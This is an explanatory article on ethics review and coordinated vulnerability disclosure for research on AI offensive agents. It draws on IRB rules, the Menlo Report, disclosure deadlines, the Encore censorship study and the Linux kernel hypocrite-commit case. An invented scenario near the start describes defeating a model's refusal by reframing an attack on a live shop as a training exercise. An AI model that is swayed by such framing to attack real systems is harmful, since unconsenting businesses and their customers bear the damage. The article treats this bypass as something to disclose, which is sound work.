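# Ethics Review and Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure in Research on AI-Driven Attacks

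## What ethics review and coordinated disclosure are

Ethics review and coordinated disclosure are safeguards for research that could harm people outside the laboratory. In ethics review, a committee examines a study before it begins and judges whether the researchers have protected the people it could affect. In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a security flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Ethics review came from medicine, and coordinated disclosure came from computer security. Researchers now have to apply both to AI systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own, though both practices are decades older than those systems.

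A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program that connects an LLM to tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The program runs the command that the model writes, returns the result to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) defines an offensive agent as software in which one or more models select and execute hostile steps against a target, such as scouting a network, exploiting a flaw or gaining administrator rights. The definition excludes chatbots that only explain how to break into a server, but it includes systems that wait for a human to approve each command, because the model still proposes the attack and the software still executes it.

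Suppose that a university team builds an offensive agent and points it at the live website of a furniture retailer. The agent runs on a commercial model, which at first refuses to attack a real shop. The team adds a paragraph to the instructions describing the site as a training exercise, and the refusals stop. Within an hour the agent finds that anyone who changes a number in a web address can read another customer's order. The fault lies in a shop program that thousands of other retailers use, and nobody has reported it before. The team writes a paper. It now faces four separate questions:

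- Did the team study people? An ethics board decides this, ideally before the agent runs.
- Did the retailer agree to the test? Only the retailer can give permission to attack its site.
- Who must hear of the flaw? The retailer can take the page offline, but only the maker of the shop program can repair it for everyone else.
- Who must hear of the safeguard bypass, the added paragraph that got the model to do what its developer had trained it to refuse? The model's developer is the one who can close it.

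Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The retailer's written permission lets the team attack that one site, but the other shops still run the faulty program. Even if the program's maker releases a fix the next day, the same added paragraph may still work for a criminal. If the team had attacked a copy of the shop on its own computers, with invented customers, it would not have needed the retailer's permission or, probably, ethics review, but it would still have had a flaw and a bypass to report. Happe and Cito therefore score ethics review, disclosure of flaws and disclosure of bypasses as separate items when they audit papers.

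### Ethics boards and human subjects

An ethics board is any institutional body that reviews research for potential harm to people before the research starts. The American form is the institutional review board, or IRB. *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally, 2013) traces these boards to abuses in medicine. In a study that began in 1932 in Tuskegee, Alabama, doctors withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis so that they could follow the disease until the men died. The public learned of the study in 1972, and Congress passed the National Research Act two years later. The act created a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles for research on people. Federal regulations followed in 1981, and in 1991 fifteen more federal departments and agencies adopted the core of those regulations, now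 known as the Common Rule.

A researcher sends the board a plan that explains whom the study involves, what will happen to them, what data the team will keep and how people will consent. The board weighs the risks to those people against the expected value of the knowledge. It can approve the plan, demand changes or reject it, and it can halt a study that goes wrong. In the United States, government-funded research on human subjects must have IRB approval, and universities generally require it for their other human-subjects research too (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, 2025).

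Whether a study needs ethics review therefore depends on who counts as a human subject. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher does either of two things. The first is to obtain information or biological samples by intervening or interacting with the person, and then use or analyse what was obtained. The second is to obtain, use or generate private information that identifies the person. Intervention includes manipulating someone's surroundings for the research. Dittrich and Kenneally argue in *The Menlo Report* (2012), the US guidance on ethics in computing research, that this could cover tampering with a person's computer or with automated appliances in the home.

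Whether testing the furniture retailer's website counts as human subjects research depends on what the agent does. A retailer is not a living individual, and a flaw in its shop program is a property of software, so a board could reasonably find that the team studied nobody. But if the agent downloads a thousand orders to prove that the flaw is real, the team holds customers' names and addresses. If the agent emails the help desk to get a password, the team has interacted with an employee. Even then, a board might dispute whether the research is "about" the customers or the employee; Bailey and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect everyone to interpret the terms of the Common Rule in the same way. Because an offensive agent chooses its own steps, the team may not know beforehand which of these things will happen, and a board that reviews only the team's intentions will miss some of them.

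Research that involves human subjects is either exempt or non-exempt. Exempt research fits one of eight categories that the regulation treats as low-risk, and most of the Common Rule's requirements do not apply to it. The categories include many surveys and interviews, observation of public behaviour, harmless behavioural experiments on adults who agree to take part, and some studies of existing records, each with its own conditions. All other human-subjects research is non-exempt and needs review by the full board or, if the risk is minimal, by one or more experienced members in a shorter "expedited" procedure. "Exempt" is a different finding from "not human-subjects research", which means that nobody was involved in the regulation's sense. Neither finding means that the study is harmless. *The Menlo Report* warns that boards with little technical knowledge may wrongly exempt or expedite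 computing research because they do not recognise the risk in the data.

Practice varies outside the United States. In Singapore, Nanyang Technological University's *What Is a Human Subject* defines the term in almost the same words as the American definition. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) reports that European universities often have no formal review of research ideas and leave the ethical decision to the researchers. Sri Ramulu and colleagues add that review may become compulsory there only when a particular kind of funding requires it. A missing board approval is therefore weaker evidence of neglect in a European paper than in an American one.

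Even a diligent board has a narrow remit. Kohno and colleagues observe that US boards often have the capacity to assess only the direct treatment of research subjects, and that they work across the biomedical sciences, with computer security a small part of their work. A board may decline to consider a newly found flaw because the flaw is not a human subject. Some security conferences have added ethics committees, but these examine finished papers during peer review, after any harm from the experiment has happened.

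### The four principles of the Menlo Report

*The Menlo Report* was meant to close this gap. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the work and published a draft in December 2011, then an amended version in August 2012 after public comment. Its central proposal is to ask whether research could harm any humans, including those who are not its subjects. Bailey and colleagues explain that computing needs this wider test because an automated action on a network can reach millions of devices in seconds, and the researcher may never learn who owns them. In a drug trial, by contrast, the risk grows roughly with the number of participants, and the work goes slowly enough for doctors to notice trouble and stop.

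The report keeps the three Belmont principles and adds a fourth. One of the original three, respect for persons, means that people take part voluntarily and with informed consent, and that researchers consider people they never meant to study. However, a researcher who studies a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a criminal's control, cannot ask the owners of hundreds of thousands of infected home computers for permission. A board may waive consent in such a case if, among other conditions, the risk to the owners is minimal and the study would be impracticable without the waiver.

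Beneficence means avoiding harm where possible, and otherwise weighing probable harm against probable benefit for everyone affected. The report's example is a researcher who runs live malicious software to watch how it communicates with the criminals behind it. The software might escape and infect other machines despite several layers of protection. Dittrich and Kenneally would have the board compare that risk with the infections and crashes that users experience every day, and with the value of understanding the software. They do not conclude that the researcher should stop.

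Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The report applies this principle to the publication of security flaws. If a researcher publishes a flaw early, criminals may benefit first, because they can exploit it faster than developers can repair it, while developers and users bear the burden. This balance changes over time, so when to publish is an ethical choice as well as a practical one.

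The added principle, respect for law and public interest, requires researchers to find out which laws and contracts apply, be open about their methods and answer for the consequences. In security research, the most obvious of these laws are privacy and trespass statutes. A board can waive the requirement for research subjects' consent, but the waiver doesn't authorize anyone to enter a computer without its owner's permission. The team that attacked the furniture shop could therefore have had valid IRB approval and still have broken the law.

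These principles can conflict. Kohno and colleagues imagine researchers who find a flaw in a wireless medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Nobody can repair the device, and the scenario assumes that nobody will ever attack it. Telling the patients would respect their right to know, but some might then have a useful implant removed out of needless fear. Under the principle of beneficence, that harm is a reason not to tell them. The report has no rule for ranking the principles, and Kohno and colleagues find strong arguments both for telling the patients and for not telling them.

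The Department of Homeland Security has since marked the report as archived and, as Sri Ramulu and colleagues point out, has not replaced it. The report is still the field's usual reference on ethics, and security conferences still direct authors to it, although it predates LLM agents by about a decade.

### From full disclosure to coordinated disclosure

Computer security reached its own answer to the timing problem after a long dispute. In the early 1990s, a person who found a flaw could report it to the vendor, the company that makes the product, and wait indefinitely. Some vendors took many months to fix the flaw, some ignored the report, and some threatened the finder with legal action. Meanwhile, users did not know about a weakness that attackers might already have found. Full disclosure, the practice of publishing a flaw without first giving the vendor time to fix it, arose in reaction.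 Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993, became its best-known outlet. Supporters argued that vendors responded only to publicity, and that administrators who knew of a flaw could at least switch off the affected service. Critics objected that every criminal on the list learned of the flaw at the same time, before a fix was available.

Vendors favoured private reporting and called it "responsible disclosure". Kohno and colleagues note that the phrase assumes one party's view of responsible behaviour. It implies that a finder who waited a year for an unresponsive company, then published to warn its customers, acted irresponsibly. "Coordinated disclosure" describes the procedure without assigning blame. Microsoft adopted the newer term in 2010 and much of the industry followed, although the older one still appears in many papers and policies.

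Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, give a plain account of the practice, which has an international standard, ISO 29147. It usually runs as follows:

1. The finder reports the flaw in private. A good report names the affected version, explains how to trigger the fault and says what an attacker would gain.
2. The vendor confirms it. Engineers reproduce the fault and tell the finder whether they accept it as a security problem. Disagreements tend to begin here, since a vendor may regard the behaviour as intended.
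3. The vendor writes, tests and releases a fix. If that will take long, it may offer a workaround, such as turning off one feature.
4. The flaw receives a public identifier from the catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The identifier consists of a year and a number, as in CVE-2020-27930. Authorised organisations, many of them vendors, assign it, often before anything is public. An administrator can then tell that a news story, a scanner's warning and a patch all concern the same flaw.
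5. The vendor and the finder publish, together or separately, and tell users how to protect themselves.

The procedure stalls when nobody answers the first message. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend Micro that buys flaws from independent finders and reports them to vendors, has fixed steps for this. Under its *Disclosure Policy*, staff try the contacts on the vendor's website or standard addresses that begin with "security@" or "support@". If they get no reply within five business days, they try again. After five more, they may turn to an intermediary. If every reasonable attempt fails, they may publish fifteen business days after the first contact.

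A coordinator is an outside organisation that passes reports between finders and vendors and helps them agree on a disclosure date. Many coordinators are computer emergency response teams, or CERTs. The oldest, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, dates from 1988. Lent and colleagues write that if the vendor no longer exists and criminals would probably exploit the flaw once it became public, the finder can tell only a CERT or a trusted group of defenders. If the retailer in the invented study did not know who wrote its shop program, the team could take the flaw to a coordinator.

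### How long a vendor gets

The disclosure window is the time a finder gives a vendor or maintainer before publishing. For years the best-known window was the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software. The policy gave vendors 90 days to release a fix and users a further 30 days to install it. Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, so a patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90, Project Zero published that day, unless the vendor could promise one within another 14 days and obtained a grace period. Vendors had only seven days to fix a flaw that attackers were already using.

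The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it. The limit was once 180 days, and the programme's staff say the cut helped to shorten the time vendors take. If a vendor's first patch fails, the programme allows 30, 60 or 90 days for a second attempt, depending on the severity of the flaw and how close attackers are to using it. The security company VulnCheck also allows 120 days, a limit it kept when it revised its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* in March 2026.

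A deadline of this kind retains part of full disclosure within the coordinated procedure. The finder agrees to wait, but the vendor knows that the flaw will be published after the deadline whether or not a fix exists. The Zero Day Initiative promises never to keep a flaw quiet because a vendor does not want to deal with it. Some evidence suggests that the pressure works. Project Zero (2019, later updated) reported that one vendor's response time had improved by 40 per cent over seven years and that another had doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are the team's own figures for two unnamed companies, and other changes over the same years may have contributed. Project Zero extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One was Spectre and Meltdown, a set of flaws in computer processors, for which vendors had 216 days.

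Project Zero has since changed its terms twice. In July 2025 it announced a trial in which it names the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details (Willis, 2025). On 13 November 2026 it dropped the extra 30 days. Under the new rule, set out in *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), it publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not a patch exists. That period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Google's separate company-wide policy, which sets the seven-day limit, still covers flaws already under attack.

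## Internet measurement and the origin of the ethics section

A disclosure deadline governs what a researcher does with a flaw after finding it, not whether the experiment itself was acceptable. Much of computing's argument about what makes an experiment acceptable took place in Internet measurement, a field that seldom involves attacks. It studies how the network behaves in practice, such as which sites people can reach, how traffic travels, and which machines have weak settings. Passive measurement records traffic as it passes some point, while active measurement sends traffic out and records the replies. Scanning is an active method that sends a small message to many addresses to see which ones answer.

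Internet measurement researchers deal only with machines, but people own those machines and produce the traffic, and researchers can't ask them all for consent. *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (Amin, Athar and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 of the 26 researchers in one measurement group in the European Union. One of them had scanned the whole internet, and said that asking for permission first would have meant writing to the administrators of some 60,000 networks and waiting years for replies. Asking the users of those networks would have meant contacting far more people.

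The data is also more personal than it looks. Partridge and Allman, in *Addressing Ethical Considerations in Network Measurement Papers* (2015), give the example of an encrypted login. Encryption hides what someone types, but the pauses between transmissions hint at where their fingers were on the keyboard, and so at the password. A timing method that other researchers published in 2001 could probably recover passwords from recordings made in the 1980s. Removing identifying details helps, but it can ruin the study, because a researcher who wants to follow one infected computer over several weeks has to be able to tell it apart from the others.

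### Encore: testing censorship through other people's browsers

The best-known dispute concerned Encore, a system for detecting web censorship. To learn whether a government blocks a site, somebody inside the country generally has to try to open it. Earlier projects asked volunteers to install software, and they stayed small. Burnett and Feamster (2015), in *Encore*, used the browsers of people who had not volunteered. It worked like this:

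1. The owner of an ordinary website adds one line of code to a page.
2. When someone opens the page, the visitor's browser silently requests a small file, such as an icon, from a second site that the visitor's government may block.
3. Browsers stop a page from reading another site's content, but they do let the page know whether an embedded image loaded or failed.
4. The browser sends that result to the researchers, who infer the country from the visitor's internet address.

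A single failure to load a site doesn't show that the site is blocked, because the connection may be bad. Burnett and Feamster assumed that an unblocked site loads at least 70 per cent of the time. They counted a site as blocked in a country only if its success rate was significantly below that level there but not elsewhere. Between May 2014 and January 2015 they recorded 141,626 measurements from 88,260 IP addresses in 170 countries, with the help of at least 17 website owners. The results confirmed that China, Iran and Pakistan blocked YouTube and that China and Iran blocked Twitter and Facebook.

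The danger lay in the second step. The request for a forbidden site came from the visitor's own address, so in a censor's records it would look as though the visitor had tried to read the site. The researchers' own timeline shows how their view of this risk changed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By February 2014 | Informal talks with Georgia Tech's ethics board conclude that Encore is not human-subjects research |
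| Mid-March 2014 | Collection from real visitors begins, using more than 300 web addresses |
| 18 March 2014 | The researchers start to discuss ethics with a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute |
| 2 April 2014 | They limit the tests to site icons, in order to get more data per target |
| 5 May 2014 | Out of ethical concern, they limit the tests to the icons of a few sites |
| 7 May 2014 | They submit a paper to the Internet Measurement Conference (IMC), with results from the March list |
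| 17 September 2014 | After sceptical comments from IMC, they request a formal review, and Georgia Tech's board declines |
| 30 January 2015 | They submit a paper to SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference, with results from the May list only |
| 6 February 2015 | Princeton's board, which SIGCOMM's chairs wanted consulted, also finds no human subjects |

For about seven weeks, strangers' browsers requested addresses from the longer list, which came from Herdict, a project that collects reports of blocked sites. Herdict's targets include human rights and press freedom organisations. The published paper covers only Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which browsers contact routinely because so many pages embed their buttons and videos. That change followed from questions that Bendert Zevenbergen of the Oxford Internet Institute and a colleague had put to the researchers. Neither board had asked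 for it. *No Encore for Encore?* (2015), which Zevenbergen later wrote with the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan, examines the case principle by principle.

The danger to visitors is uncertain. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Ethics in Networked Systems Research* (2015) describes a hypothetical Chinese citizen whose laptop keeps requesting the website of Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, but Narayanan and Zevenbergen note that Encore's full list of addresses contains no Falun Gong site. They found little information on whether governments punish people merely for trying to open a blocked page.

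SIGCOMM's program committee accepted Encore after a heated debate and printed a statement above the abstract, which the textbook Bit by Bit says SIGCOMM had never done before. The committee praised the technical work but declined to endorse either the technique or the experiments. It wanted future guidelines to rule out experiments that expose users to an appreciable risk of substantial harm without informed consent. Under the conference's rules, the committee said, it would have rejected the paper unread if the authors had not consulted their review boards, or if a board had found the work unethical. The paper met this requirement because the authors had consulted both boards, which said only that the study was outside their remit.

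The committee objected that Encore's hidden requests, unlike an advertising tracker's, did not even notionally reflect what the user set out to do. It also objected that visitors might face reprisals in countries without due process, and that most people who live under censorship would probably have refused to take part.

Burnett and Feamster answered that consent was impractical because it meant explaining obscure browser features in many languages. It would also have limited the study to the activists and researchers who already take such risks. They argued that consent doesn't make anyone safer and may put visitors at more risk, because a visitor who has agreed can no longer say that the browser acted alone. Narayanan and Zevenbergen reply that this excuse helps only where a court would listen to it, and that universities should not take their standards from advertisers. The comparison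 with ordinary browsing is fairly convincing for a Facebook icon but much weaker for a site that hardly any page loads in the background, so it supports the final design better than the original one. A visible notice with an opt-out on every participating page would have been a compromise. Encore did offer an opt-out, and its installation instructions explained how to tell visitors about it, but according to its FAQ, website owners were not required to tell them.

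### Why the boards found nothing to review

Both boards applied the federal definition of a human subject, and on a narrow reading they were right, because Encore collected information about censors. It also recorded visitors' internet addresses, but whether such an address identifies a person has long been disputed. European data rules treat it as an identifier, while the US office that oversees research on people had issued no formal statement. Narayanan and Zevenbergen argue that the definition has a different gap. It covers information that the investigator obtains about a person, and its drafters probably did not imagine an experiment that would lead a third party, here the censor, to collect information about that person. Because the boards found no human subjects, they never had to decide whether the risk was low enough to waive consent.

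Van der Ham and van Rijswijk-Deij (2017), in *Ethics and Internet Measurements*, suggest two further explanations. The boards may have lacked the technical knowledge to see how the experiment involved people, or the researchers may have failed to see this or explain it. Program committees also had no way to raise their concerns with the boards.

A more general account comes from Pauley and McDaniel, in *Understanding the Ethical Frameworks of Internet Measurement Studies* (2023). They describe three mistakes that a board without network expertise can make:

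- It can fail to notice the human subjects. A study of hostile scanning may also record private traffic from ordinary users whose devices have the wrong settings, and US law makes no exception for people whom a study includes by accident.
- It can accept weak anonymisation. Researchers have inferred personal information from a supposedly anonymous set of Netflix film ratings, and the technical details that a web browser gives away are often enough to single out its user.
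- It can overlook a harm that follows from publication. A list of addresses that send out attack traffic looks like a list of attackers, but many of them belong to people with hijacked devices, and the list tells other criminals which homes have an unprotected machine.

The second mistake is well documented. Van der Ham and van Rijswijk-Deij recall a 2008 dataset about a cohort of students at an American university. A board reviewed the plan to release it and saw no problem, but others soon identified the students. They also describe New York's taxi records, in which the city had replaced each licence number with a scrambled code. There were so few possible numbers that a recipient of the data could reverse the codes. The older, still common kind of internet address has the same weakness, because it has about four billion possible values and a computer can scramble each one until it finds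 a match.

Amin and colleagues heard similar complaints a decade after Encore. One interviewee said that the board at another institute served the medical faculty and had no computer scientist on it. Another had submitted a single scanning project to a board three times, first for approval of four months of work, then for six more months, and then for permission to continue. A third doubted that adding experts would help much, because measurement researchers themselves find the risks hard to judge. All 16 interviewees belonged to one group, so their experience may not be typical, but it is consistent with what happened to Encore.

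### Partridge and Allman's proposal

If boards cannot judge this work, the next outsiders to see it are the program committees. Partridge and Allman, who had served on and led such committees, thought they struggled because measurement researchers had no shared ethical norms, so reviewers applied different ethical ideas from the authors' and often had to guess the authors' reasoning. Calls for papers gave little help. IMC's, for instance, included an instruction to act ethically but no further guidance.

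In 2015 they proposed that every measurement paper include an ethics section answering two questions. Could collecting the data reasonably be expected to cause tangible harm to anyone's well-being? Could the data, with current techniques, reveal private or confidential information about individuals? Authors who answered yes to either would explain what they had done about it. If a study raised no ethical issues, one sentence saying so would be enough.

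They chose this format so that authors could defend their choices and reviewers would have something specific to criticise. Since journals and conferences would publish the section, later researchers could copy good precautions, and norms would build up from examples. They kept the list short because they believed a few questions could catch 80 per cent of the issues, while a long list would use up a paper's limited pages and still miss some. They also declined to set thresholds. A single ping, the smallest kind of probe, does slight harm at most, and a sustained flood can do serious harm, but the two of them could not agree on the point at which a short burst becomes dangerous.

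A longer version in 2016 had four questions. One of the new ones covered data collected by someone else. For example, an anonymous person or group had built a botnet called Carna from more than 400,000 devices with factory-set passwords, used it to survey the internet, and released the results. A researcher who downloads that survey does no further damage to the devices but benefits from a break-in. The proposal required authors who reuse data to cite an existing discussion of how it was collected or supply one. The last question covered any other ethical issue specific to the work.

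Partridge and Allman deliberately left out the ethics of a paper's results. They held that researchers are committed to publishing knowledge, including techniques that others could misuse. That made sense for traffic surveys, but it leaves out important questions when the result is itself an attack tool. A team could test an offensive agent on its own computers, truthfully answer no to both of the original questions, and never discuss whether to release the code or whom to tell about the flaws it found.

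After the Encore dispute, SIGCOMM hosted a workshop for 55 participants from computer science, law, philosophy and the social sciences. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, its main recommendation was to replace the single verdict with a continuing dialogue between researchers and their reviewers. Participants also wanted researchers to answer a basic list of ethical questions at the proposal stage.

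### An audit of ten papers and nine calls

By the early 2020s, most major security and measurement conferences mentioned ethics in their calls for papers. Pauley and McDaniel examined how authors responded, using ten measurement papers from 2018 to 2022, all accepted by venues whose calls raised ethics. For each paper, they recorded where the researchers had collected data, what kind of data it was, whom they meant to study, who else might appear in the data, whether there was an ethics section, when the data was anonymised, and whether the method sent traffic to anyone. Happe and Cito later used a similar approach on papers about AI hacking agents.

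Seven of the ten papers studied scanners, mostly by recording whatever arrived at a set of internet addresses. Three studied ordinary users, and one paper belongs to both groups. A study of scanners can also record traffic from ordinary users, for example when a rented address used to belong to a company whose customers' devices still try to connect to it. All three papers about users discussed ethics. One paper on scanners had no ethics section, although it recorded traffic at addresses that legitimate visitors also used. Its authors had tried to filter those visitors out.

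Every paper anonymised its published results to some degree. Precautions were stricter where the researchers did more than observe. One team put software packages online under misspelt names to count how many developers downloaded them by mistake. The team made sure that the packages were harmless, accepted that some developers would be confused, and deleted everything afterwards. Another team ran a server that appeared to be one criminals could use to flood a victim with traffic, and took care that it could not send such a flood. Only one paper reported that users had opted in, and they had done so through a Chrome browser setting that is switched on by default in new installations, which is a weak form of consent.

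Pauley and McDaniel infer some working norms from this. Reviewers accept the recording of scanners without their permission. They accept data from ordinary users if it is incidental, anonymous or well protected, and they expect more care from anyone who sends traffic to people outside the study. The evidence is slight, however, because the sample is only ten papers, one of which is Pauley and McDaniel's own. All ten were also accepted, so they cannot show what reviewers would reject. Pauley and McDaniel acknowledge this last problem and ask conferences to publish anonymised accounts of papers rejected on ethical grounds.

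They also compared the calls for papers of nine venues (the paper's text gives eight, but its table lists nine). IMC had mentioned ethics since 2009 and the USENIX Security Symposium since 2013. The last of the nine to do so started in 2021. The calls had different requirements. USENIX Security's 2023 call stated that ethics board approval did not rule out further objections. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy considered a disclosure window of 45 to 90 days before publication consistent with authors' obligations. The call from ASIACCS, an Asian security conference, did not mention ethics boards. Several of these venues have since tightened their rules.

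IMC's 2022 call made an ethics statement compulsory and supplied a sentence for papers with nothing to report: "This work does not raise any ethical issues." Some researchers Amin and colleagues interviewed thought this had made the exercise hollow. One called ethics sections a "fig leaf", and another said that authors use the sentence when it is untrue and nobody notices. The first also defended the sentence, because a test between a few computers in one rack leaves little to discuss. Reviewers have to work out for themselves whether the sentence is true.

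### Scanning customs and offensive agents

For daily decisions, the interviewees relied more on supervisors, colleagues and the habits of other scanning teams than on boards or conference rules. Some of those habits are old; Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, published measurement guidelines in 1991. Van der Ham and van Rijswijk-Deij set out the modern version. Before scanning, a researcher checks whether somebody already has the data. The scanning machines' names and registry entries lead to a web page with an explanation and contact details. The researcher warns the university's security staff, answers complaints within 24 hours, stops scanning anyone who objects and monitors the load.

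Amin and colleagues' interviewees also test their software in a laboratory first, keep the scan rate low, and avoid starting at a weekend, when nobody may be around to answer. Even so, one team scanned a million addresses that all led to the same badly configured router, and nobody behind it could connect. A doctoral student's first scan cut off the student's own institute. Other operators restart a mail server that keeps stopping and never learn that a scan is the cause. An opt-out protects only those who notice the scan and can trace it, so an absence of complaints is weak evidence that a scan did no harm.

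All this assumes that the researcher knows what the software will send. A scanner sends much the same message to every address, so the researcher can test that message beforehand. An offensive agent chooses its steps as it goes, so it may act differently on the furniture retailer's real site than it did in a test on a copy.

Identification carries over fairly well, because the team can send all of the agent's traffic through one labelled address that the retailer can look up. This stops working if the agent breaks into a second machine and continues from there, since the traffic then has somebody else's address. A label may also spoil a test of whether the retailer's staff would notice an intruder, in which case someone senior at the retailer has to know about the test in advance.

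A program between the agent and the network can easily cap requests per second, whatever the model outputs. This cap protects less than it does in scanning, because one command that deletes the order database does more damage than a million pings. The team therefore also needs to limit which machines the agent can reach and what its commands can change. It should enforce these limits in ordinary software, since a model may misinterpret or fail to follow a written instruction.

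Of the practices used in internet scanning, the opt-out transfers worst to AI agents. It is tolerable in scanning because the first message is almost harmless and anyone who objects can refuse further ones. An agent may break in on its first visit, so researchers need permission beforehand. That permission also has to cover whatever the agent finds. If an agent testing a retailer discovers a password for the retailer's payment company, the retailer cannot consent on that company's behalf. A reply within 24 hours is also of little use when software has found a serious flaw in one hour, so someone has to watch the run and be able to stop it.

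Data handling becomes harder too. One of Amin and colleagues' interviewees keeps sensitive data on internal systems and never uploads it to an outside service. But an agent that runs on a commercial model, by design, sends every result to that model. If it opens a customer's order, the model's developer receives the name and address before anyone on the team can discard them. The team can avoid this by running a model on its own computers, or by testing against a copy of the shop with invented customers.

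## The Linux kernel study of 2020 and the conference rules that followed

The people whose browsers ran Encore's tests did not know they were part of a study. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota ran an experiment that also depended on its subjects not knowing about it. They sent deliberately flawed code to the developers of the Linux kernel to see whether it would pass review. A leading security conference accepted the resulting paper, the developers objected, and the researchers withdrew it in 2021. Several conferences then set up ethics committees.

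The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs most web servers and all Android phones. Anyone may propose a change by emailing a patch, a short file of edits, to a public mailing list. A maintainer, the developer responsible for that part of the kernel, reads the patch and accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. An accepted patch becomes a commit, a permanent entry in the project's history. In their paper, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu used the term "hypocrite commit" for a small patch that fixes a minor fault but also introduces a new one that reviewers would struggle to see.

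### Five patches under false names

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports the kernel, has a Technical Advisory Board of senior developers. In its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, the Technical Advisory Board (2021) traced five patches sent between 4 and 21 August 2020 from Gmail accounts in the names of "James Bond" and "George Acosta". Contributors must agree to a legal statement about the code they submit, and the kernel's rules forbid them to agree under a false name.

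Four of the patches belonged to the study, and three of those contained a real flaw:

- The patch of 9 August copied an earlier bad change and cited an automated bug-finding tool in its support. The maintainers quickly recognised it as invalid.
- A reviewer spotted the fault in a patch of 20 August within five hours. Taking the sender for a beginner, the reviewer explained how to write a correct version, and the sender ignored the advice.
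- The patch of 21 August waited six days for a reply. The maintainer then found it incorrect and suggested what to do instead. The sender admitted the mistake and apologised for the bother.

The fourth patch was supposed to be flawed, but the researchers had misunderstood that part of the kernel, and the patch was correct. The maintainer accepted it, but the kernel's developers later asked for its removal because of the false name. The fifth was apparently an honest fix. Its author had already set up a computer to send mail as James Bond, and the patch went out under that name by accident.

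No deliberately flawed patch entered the kernel, and the Technical Advisory Board concluded that the kernel's review process had worked as intended. The program committee of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), which had accepted the paper, noted, however, that developers had rejected the three patches for various reasons, not necessarily because of the planted bugs (IEEE S&P, 2021). It also found the paper's description of the patches ambiguous and in places misleading, and the evidence for its main claims unconvincing.

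In *An open letter to the Linux community* (University of Minnesota, 2021), Lu, Wu and their colleague Aditya Pakki explained that maintainers were not told about the study because they would then have been on the lookout for the flawed patches. The difficulty was real, but deceiving the maintainers was not the only way around it. The IEEE S&P committee thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project would have had at least as much scientific value and far less potential for harm. The researchers could also have asked a few senior kernel developers for permission without telling the others, much as companies do when a manager approves a fake phishing email to test the staff.

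### From acceptance to withdrawal

Two of the paper's four reviewers recommended acceptance and two weak acceptance, which put it in the top 5 per cent of submissions. One member of the program committee briefly raised a possible ethical concern, but nobody took it up. The committee met online because of the pandemic, and it did not discuss the paper at that meeting since the reviewers already agreed.

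In November 2020 the researchers posted the abstract on Twitter. By 22 November Sarah Jamie Lewis, who ran the Open Privacy Research Society, was publicly questioning the study's ethics. On 1 December she, Linderud, Torres-Arias and a fourth security specialist wrote to the conference's chairs. In their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, they objected that the researchers had experimented on developers without any sign of IRB approval. They also worried about the kernel itself, because its core developers seemed not to have heard of the study and could not tell which patches to check. Automated tools copy commits into older versions of Linux, so a bad commit could spread without the later correction.

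The researchers went to their IRB only then, at the chairs' request. The IRB determined that the study was not human-subjects research, and the chairs and reviewers decided to keep the paper. IEEE S&P has since called this sequence a mistake, because researchers should obtain an IRB's determination before they run a study or submit a paper about it.

On 6 April 2021, Pakki sent the kernel's developers five new patches of poor quality. They came from a separate project that looked for bugs automatically, and the university maintains that the team sent them in good faith. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, thought they were a second experiment, and on 20 April he asked other developers to reject everything from the university. The next day, Heimdahl and Terveen (2021), the heads of the computer science department, wrote in *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research*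 that they had just learned the details of the research and had suspended it. The researchers apologised on 24 April and withdrew the paper on 26 April, before the IEEE S&P committee could hold a planned vote on retracting it.

More than 80 kernel developers helped check 435 earlier commits linked to the university. They found 349 correct and 39 in need of repair. Other developers had already corrected another 25, and the rest were obsolete, very old or, in one case, removed at the author's request. Nearly all of the 435 commits were honest attempts to fix bugs, yet more than 60 were faulty and maintainers had accepted them. These faulty commits are better evidence that flawed code can pass review than anything in the experiment, and the researchers could have found them in public records without deceiving anyone.

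The suspicion also did some harm to the researchers. Machek (2021), a kernel developer, pointed out on the mailing list that there had been no deception in 2021, yet a message of 29 April still described the university's commits as made in bad faith. He asked whether the community owed the researchers an apology too. Cook (2021), a member of the Technical Advisory Board, accepted the university's apology on 9 May and thanked the team for its earlier fixes.

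### What the IRB's ruling left open

The IRB decided that the study, as described to it, fell outside its authority. In its timeline, the Technical Advisory Board calls this an apparent "exemption", which is a different finding.

The IRB's ruling is open to argument even on the narrow legal point. The researchers clearly interacted with living people, but the federal definition of human subjects research also requires obtaining information *about* those people. The researchers described their subject as the patching process, which supports the IRB. But an experiment that records whether a reviewer notices a hidden fault does record something about that reviewer. IEEE S&P's committee members exchanged more than 170 messages about the case in 2021 and never agreed on whether the maintainers had been direct human subjects.

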